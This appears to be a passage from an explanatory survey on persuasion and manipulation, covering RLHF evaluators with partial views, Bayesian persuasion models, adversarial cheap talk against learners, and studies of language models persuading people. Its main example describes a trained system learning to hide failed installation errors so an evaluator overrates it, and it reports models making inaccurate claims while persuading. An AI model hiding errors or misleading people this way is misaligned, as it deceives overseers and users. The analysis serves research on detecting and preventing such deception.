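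*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' beliefs before and after the debate, so judges who changed their minds can be distinguished from those who were right all along. The advisers' advantage came from their greater ability and the judges' lack of expertise, rather than only from a hidden text. It was largest over human judges and open-source models, and smallest over proprietary models. Human judges corrected themselves but the weaker models did not, so experiments that use weaker models in place of people may understate how much people learn from debate.

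### An evaluator who sees only the log

In the games so far, the sender's messages were words. An AI system can also affect what a person believes through which parts of its work it leaves visible. This matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of outputs, a program fits a reward function that predicts their choices, and the system learns to maximize that reward.

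Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, ask what happens when the evaluator sees only part of what the system did. Let *G*(*s*) be the true value to her of a sequence of events *s*, and let *B*(*s* | *o*) be the probability she gives to that sequence after observing *o*. Her estimate of the value is

*Ĝ*(*o*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) · *G*(*s*), summed over the sequences.

When she compares *o* with *o*′, she prefers *o* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(*Ĝ*(*o*) − *Ĝ*(*o*′)))). The higher β is, the more reliably she picks the one she thinks is better. Standard training assumes that she sees everything, so it treats her estimates as the true values. If each sequence always produces the same observation, the system learns to maximise the average of *Ĝ*, its apparent value, rather than the average of *G*, its true value.

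Lang and colleagues define two failures, both relative to the policy that is truly best. In deceptive inflation, the system makes the evaluator overestimate its value more, on average, and appears more valuable as a result. In overjustification, the system makes her underestimate its value less, but its true value is lower. For example, a student overjustifies when he spends a whole meeting proving how hard he worked and leaves no time to plan the next step.

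They prove that if the policy that looks best differs from the policy that is best, and neither is tied for best on the other measure, the first must show at least one of these failures. Apparent value equals true value plus average overestimation minus average underestimation. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the policy that is best, so it must have more average overestimation, less average underestimation, or both.

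In the main example, a system has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, which lets programs compute on the graphics card. The driver is worth 1 and CUDA another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, or 6 if the system also hides the error message. The evaluator reads the log, which always reports success. If it mentions the driver but not CUDA, the system either stopped after the driver (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth 1 − 6 = −5). If she assigns probability *h* to a hidden failure, such a log has an expected value of 1 − 6*h*.

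| What the system does | True value, CUDA succeeds 50% of the time | Apparent value, *h* = 0.5 | True value, CUDA succeeds 10% of the time | Apparent value, *h* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When CUDA succeeds half of the time and *h* is 0.5, the system learns to hide errors. The evaluator values a success at 11 and a silent log at −2, so hiding errors appears to be worth (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5 on average. Its true value is 3, and this overestimate of 1.5 is an example of deceptive inflation. In general, the system learns to hide errors when the evaluator values a silent log above a visible failure, which is worth −4. This happens when *h* is below 5/6.

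When CUDA rarely succeeds, the best choice is to stop after installing the driver. But an evaluator with *h* = 0.9 suspects a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. The system therefore learns to try the installation and show the error. This behavior, called overjustification, makes the system more open but lowers the true value by 3.5.

### What a fuller view changes

Suppose the evaluator could see every command and error. Each log would have only one explanation, and apparent and true values would be equal. In the first case, the system's highest apparent value would fall from 4.5 to 3.5, and its true value would rise from 3 to 3.5. This fits the pattern for known observations, where the sender loses and the receiver gains.

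In the second case, the system's highest apparent value would rise from −2.5 to 1, so the system would benefit from being watched. Under the earlier theorem, this can't happen to a sender who commits to a rule that the receiver knows. Here the system doesn't commit to a rule, and the evaluator's belief about silent logs doesn't depend on what the system does. Lang and colleagues show that if the evaluator knew the system's policy and reasoned by Bayes' rule, apparent and true value would be equal even if she observed nothing, because her estimates would have to average out to the truth, just as posteriors average to the prior.

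Letting the evaluator see more of the evidence, but not all of it, can make matters worse, as an example not in the paper shows. Suppose the evaluator sees a silent log. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it hides a disaster (worth −10), a 70 percent chance that the system did no work (worth 0) and a 20 percent chance that the work was a clean success (worth 10), so she values the log at 1. The system can cause the disaster but not the success. It can also do a small visible job worth 2, so it learns to do that.

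Suppose the log also records whether the system did any work. If it did and the log shows no error, the outcome was either the disaster or the success. She thinks the success is twice as likely, so she values that log at about 3.3. The system now learns to cause the disaster, and the true value of what it does falls from 2 to −10. If she had known what the system could do, recording whether it worked would have done no harm.

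### Correcting for what the evaluator missed

If nobody can give the evaluator a full view, the training program could account for her beliefs by looking for values that explain her choices given what she saw and how she interpreted it. Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons may not determine those values. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour, her choices can't rule out any change in the values of events that averages to zero under her beliefs after every possible log, provided the change fits a model in which rewards add up step by step. Lang and colleagues call the set of these changes the ambiguity.

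The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system turned off error messages. Both versions are really worth 11, but if the evaluator considers them equally likely, she would make the same choices if success were worth 1 with error messages on and 21 with them off. A program that settled on 1 and 21 would value hiding errors at (21 − 5)/2 = 8 and showing them at (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so it would train the system to hide errors even though it had modelled her beliefs perfectly.

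In another example, a system installs Python and may then install NumPy, a mathematics library. A successful NumPy installation leaves no trace in the log unless the system prints a long report, which the evaluator dislikes. If she believes with probability 0.9 that silence means success, standard training teaches the system to skip NumPy. If she gives success a probability of 0.1, the system learns to print the long report. Here her other comparisons show the value of stopping after Python, so no ambiguity remains. In both cases, taking her beliefs into account led to the right behaviour, which is to install NumPy without printing the report.

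Lang and colleagues simulated two settings of each example. Taking the evaluator's beliefs into account produced the best policy in three of the four cases. It failed in the CUDA case with *h* = 0.5, where the system still hid errors. The system learned the best policy in the other CUDA case despite the ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

These simulations gave the program the evaluator's exact beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But real evaluators differ from one another, and nobody forms a belief about every event behind a long log. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's beliefs about only the features that matter to them. Other options are to pay for a full inspection of some outputs or to let the evaluator question the system. Questioning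 would help only if the system's answers were reliable, which was the problem in the consultancy experiments.

### When the evaluator also acts

Lang and colleagues' evaluator only judges, and her observations depend only on the state of the system's environment. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) uses a broader model in which a human and an AI assistant have the same reward. Both can make private observations at several points and act in ways that change what the other sees.

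Since their interests coincide, the assistant has no reason to mislead a human who can take in everything without effort. When reading does take effort, the assistant may have a reason to hide something. If an installation prints a thousand harmless warnings and one serious one, suppressing the harmless ones helps her find the serious one. The assistant could do this with the same command that hid the failed CUDA installation, so a log with missing messages isn't enough to show manipulation.

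Choosing which warnings to show is harder for the assistant when the user has private information. The assistant may classify a warning about an old file format as harmless, while the user knows that a colleague still uses that format. Suppressing the warning removes information she needed, even though she and the assistant have exactly the same goals. Showing her every warning avoids that mistake, but she may then overlook the serious one among the other thousand.

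## Can a sender manipulate a receiver who sees everything it sees?

Suppose the professor and the employer both see each candidate's test result and nothing else. The professor can still write letters, but a letter can depend only on the result and on chance. Among candidates with the same result, a strong one is therefore as likely as a weak one to get any particular letter, so the letter's probability cancels out of Bayes' rule. The letter doesn't change the employer's belief, and the professor does no better than by staying silent, even when the test is a poor guide to a candidate's strength.

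The argument assumes that the employer knows how often strong and weak candidates pass, applies Bayes' rule, and has already worked out what to do after each result. It also assumes that she has taken in what she can see, which a receiver with limited attention may not have done. When one of these assumptions fails, a sender may be able to influence a receiver who sees everything it sees, including one like the receiver in Reaching Goals, who could see her own apple.

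### Arguing about what the evidence means

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019, journal version 2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a receiver who sees all the data but is unsure how to interpret them. The sender offers her a model, which gives the probability of the data in each state. She adopts it if, given her prior, it makes the data she saw at least as likely as her own default model does. She then updates by Bayes' rule, using the model she adopted.

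In one of their examples, an investor named Pat is considering a fund that had high returns last year. He thinks 20 percent of such funds are good, and he will invest if this one has at least a 50 percent chance of being good. In his default model, good funds have high returns 75 percent of the time and bad funds 25 percent. The probability of high returns is therefore 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35. Given those returns, the chance that the fund is good is 0.15/0.35, or 43 percent, so he doesn't invest.

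A broker who has seen the same returns could claim that good funds always have high returns and bad funds never do. Under that model this fund is certainly good, but the probability of high returns is only 0.20, compared with 0.35 under Pat's own model, so Pat keeps his own. The broker can persuade him by still claiming that good funds always have high returns, but that bad funds have them 18.75 percent of the time. The probability of high returns is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1875 = 0.35, the same as under Pat's model, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the receiver adopts the sender's model in a tie. Pat now gives the fund a 0.20/0.35 = 57 percent chance of being good, and he invests.

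The limit on what the broker can achieve follows from Bayes' rule. Pat's belief in a state is its prior probability, times the probability of the data in that state, divided by the overall probability of the data. The middle term is at most 1, and the model must make the data at least as likely as his default does. So

highest belief = prior ÷ probability of the data under the default model,

or 1 if this number is larger. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that the sender can produce any belief that respects this limit in every state, provided the receiver will consider any model. If Pat thought that only 10 percent of funds were good, the limit would be 0.10/0.30 = 33 percent, and no model could persuade him to invest. If the returns were so unusual that his default gave them a probability of only 7 percent, the broker could convince him that the fund was certainly good.

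### When more data helps the sender

In the letter example, this rule gives a very different result from the earlier theorem on known observations. Suppose the professor and the employer see only the result of a test with accuracy 0.8, and the employer's default model is correct. Without the professor's influence, she hires the 40 percent of candidates who pass. But a fail has probability 0.6, so the professor can raise her belief that a failed candidate is strong to (1/3)/0.6 = 0.56. He does this by claiming that strong candidates always fail this test and weak ones fail 40 percent of the time. An employer who will consider any model then hires everyone who fails as well as everyone who passes.

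The professor's payoff rises from 0.40 to 1, more than the 2/3 the professor could get from private knowledge of every candidate when the employer had no test. The employer's payoff falls from 0.133 to −0.333, so she would do better to ignore both the test and the professor. A Bayesian receiver who knows the signalling scheme can never do worse than she would by ignoring her information.

Further failed tests make it easier for the professor to argue for a candidate. The table assumes that the tests are independent and each has an accuracy of 0.8.

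| Failed tests | Probability of these results, true model | Belief that the candidate is strong, true model | Highest belief the professor can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Under the true model, any particular series of results becomes less likely as it gets longer. The professor chooses a model after seeing the results, so the professor can pick one in which a strong candidate would be certain to produce them.

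Whether more data limit the sender depends on whether the receiver is open to different readings of them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam call data unambiguous if the receiver applies the true model to them whatever anyone tells her. They prove that enough unambiguous data can rule out any given belief short of certainty about the true state. With enough ambiguous data, the sender can produce any belief that the unambiguous data have not ruled out. If the employer always reads the first of two failed tests correctly but will consider any model of the second, the professor can raise her belief to only 0.15, instead of 0.76.

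Few employers would believe that strong candidates always fail a test, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam call it unrealistic to assume that receivers will consider any model. An employer who insists that strong candidates pass at least as often as weak ones can't be talked into hiring someone who failed. But a sender can sometimes manipulate a receiver even with a much narrower choice of models. In another of their examples, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor starts out thinking every success rate equally likely and correctly assumes that the rate has stayed constant, so she gives the next company a 57 percent chance. A persuader tells her that something changed after the failures and only the last three companies count, which raises her estimate to 80 percent. She accepts the claim because the record has a probability of 8.3 percent if it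 is true, compared with 1.7 percent under a constant rate. A longer record would give the persuader more points at which to claim a change.

### Demanding more of an interpretation

The employer could protect herself by asking for one model that covers both passes and fails before she sees any results. In *The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2022), the receiver adopts a model only if it leaves the overall frequency of each piece of news unchanged. Her beliefs after a pass and after a fail must then average to 1/3, so the professor can't get both groups hired. But the professor can still get the 60 percent who fail hired by falsely claiming that strong candidates always fail. A receiver could also be stricter about alternatives, like the sophisticated receiver in *Causal Persuasion* (2026), who accepts a claim about what causes what only if the data rule out every other possibility.

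Hearing from a rival doesn't reliably help the employer. Suppose a rival who wants nobody hired tells her that everyone passes the test. Under that model a pass is certain, so no other model can fit the result better, and her belief returns to 1/3. She rejects the candidate and loses the 0.133 that the test was worth to her. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show more generally that with two or more persuaders and a receiver who is open to any model, there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver learns nothing from the data. The opponents in the debate experiments, by contrast, could supply passages the judge had not read.

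These results depend on a rather naive receiver, who can't think of new models herself and ignores both the sender's motives and the fact that it chose its model after seeing the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results hold qualitatively when receivers are more sceptical of biased senders or average over models instead of picking one. They also point out that a biased sender can help a receiver who couldn't otherwise interpret the data, such as a patient who needs a doctor to explain a test result.

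### Receivers who don't follow Bayes' rule

A receiver may know exactly how the test works and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang 2020, journal version 2022) keeps the basic model's sender, who commits to a scheme, but lets the receiver make systematic mistakes. For many common mistakes, her belief after a message depends only on the prior and the correct belief after that message. The sender can then still use the concave closure, but must calculate its payoff at each correct belief from the action the receiver takes under her mistaken belief.

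Such a receiver may react to a message that contains no information. Base-rate neglect, for example, is the tendency to give too little weight to the prior. In a standard formula, the receiver's odds are

(prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the message is in one state than in the other. Bayes' rule sets α and β to 1, and base-rate neglect means that α is below 1. Suppose α is 1/2, β is 1 and the professor sends the same letter about everyone. The employer's odds that a candidate is strong move from 0.5 to √0.5, or 0.71, which raises her belief from 0.33 to 0.41. That isn't enough for the original employer, but one who lost only 0.6 on a weak hire would need a belief of just 0.375, so the empty letter would get every candidate hired.

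If she applies the same formula after another empty letter, her belief rises to 0.46. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) shows that a sender never gains from providing information in stages to a Bayesian receiver, but often does with receivers who update in other ways.

A sender can also influence the receiver by repeating evidence she has already seen. A pass on a test of accuracy 0.6 raises the employer's belief that a candidate is strong only to 0.43, so she rejects the candidate. If the professor then writes "this candidate passed the test" and she counts this as a second, independent pass, her belief rises to 0.53 and she hires. Out of 300 candidates, she hires 60 strong and 80 weak ones, although the letters only repeat what she knew. De Clippel and Zhang call this mistake correlation neglect. They cite work by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin in which a sender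 facing such a receiver gets close to its best conceivable payoff.

Other mistakes protect the receiver. If the professor knows which candidates are strong but the employer moves only halfway from her prior to the correct belief, she will hire only when praise justifies a belief of at least 2/3 that the candidate is strong. The professor can then praise only 50 weak candidates along with the 100 strong ones, so the employer's payoff is 0.167, compared with 0 for a Bayesian employer. De Clippel and Zhang prove that, across all possible payoffs, no updating rule in a broad class is always better or always worse for the sender than Bayes' rule.

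### Messages that disrupt learning

A reinforcement learner may see the whole state without yet knowing what to do in it. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), an adversary attaches a message to everything such a learner observes. During training, the message is a fixed function of the current state, which the learner already sees in full, so by the standards of persuasion theory the adversary has no information to offer. The adversary chooses the function, but it can't hide anything, change the rewards, add randomness or see the learner's actions.

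Lu and colleagues prove that the adversary has no influence over a learner that stores a separate policy for each combination of state and message, provided the learner starts out treating all messages alike. Each state always comes with the same message, so changing the messages only relabels the states. They also prove that any learner guaranteed to find an optimal policy will still find one, though the messages may slow it down.

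A neural network has no such guarantee. It uses the same parameters in many states, so an update that improves its behaviour in one state can make it worse in another, and the message affects which states the network treats as similar. To train the adversary, Lu and colleagues tried a message function over a learner's entire training run, measured the result and adjusted the function. This took more than eight million training runs for the simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart.

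The learners did much worse with the adversary's messages than with random messages or strings of zeros. When Lu and colleagues trained the sender to help instead, the learners improved faster. In the pole-balancing task, the researchers found that the harmful messages made updates from early in an episode interfere with later ones, while the helpful messages made them reinforce each other. An adversary that could adapt its messages while the learner trained did less damage, because the learner eventually ignored them.

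Lu and colleagues also had the adversary teach the learner to respond to messages during training and then exploit that response afterwards. For example, a simulated robot arm learned to reach for a blue circle, but the adversary could later direct it to a yellow one. The adversary had not practised on that learner, yet it did almost as well as an agent that controlled the arm directly. The yellow circle's position didn't affect the learner's own reward, but it was random, so the later messages presumably depended on it as well as on what the learner needed to know.

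The adversary needs to practise on many similar learners, and the tasks were small. Lu and colleagues suggest defending against the attack by removing inputs that an outsider could control and watching for unusual inputs after training. They note that such inputs are hard to identify automatically because the messages contain real information about the state.

### Facts that people could have looked up

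People who talk to a language model about politics can look up most of the facts it cites. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

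The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or appealing to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, raising agreement by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the listener added less than one point. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points.

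An automated check, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 19 percent of the claims inaccurate. Telling a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. But telling a model to make facts up didn't make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making more claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 listeners. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and researched them in advance. The table shows how much each group changed listeners' views compared with a chat about a non-political subject.

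| Persuader | Increase in agreement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best crowd workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Language models limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| Language models without limits | about 13 |

In a separate experiment, listeners could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

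The models without limits made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the limited ones made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in their effects, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. Listeners were poor at noticing errors, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation with how strongly they felt their partner had made things up.

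### Information or skill?

The facts in these conversations are mostly public, but many are new to the listener. The model therefore has an informational advantage in the sense used here, even though the listener could remove much of it with a search engine. The experiments can't cleanly separate the effect of learning those facts from that of the model's skill in choosing and presenting them. Limiting the models' speed and message length reduced the number of facts, but the messages were also shorter and listeners had more time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues say that a large number of claims might work by adding evidence, by including the one argument that suits the listener, or by making the case look strong.

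Information alone probably doesn't explain the whole effect. As in the earlier experiments on contested claims, a Bayesian listener who knew what to expect from her partner would not move towards the assigned side on average. Listeners did move, which suggests that they either underestimated how much a one-sided partner could find to say or did not discount what the partner said enough.

Neither study gave some listeners the relevant facts beforehand. The closest evidence is a comparison between listeners who knew more about the issue and those who knew less. The language models' advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among the better-informed listeners and 7.0 among the less-informed. That fits the idea that knowledge protects people, but the two groups may differ in other ways, and the figures show the models' advantage over humans, not how far the models moved each group.

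### What observation can and cannot protect against

If the receiver sees the same evidence as the sender, the sender can't manipulate her by hiding or misreporting it. The sender can still mislead her about what the test measures, or influence her with a reminder that she mistakes for new evidence. To resist these, she has to understand the test and recognise what she already knows.

A receiver is safer if she can see the state itself and knows what it means. An employer who is certain that a candidate is weak doesn't need the professor's model of the test, and base-rate neglect doesn't affect her because its formula leaves certainty unchanged. The neural networks in Lu and colleagues' experiments could also observe the state, but they had not yet learned how to act on it. A person with access to the public record may still be vulnerable because she has never looked up the relevant facts.
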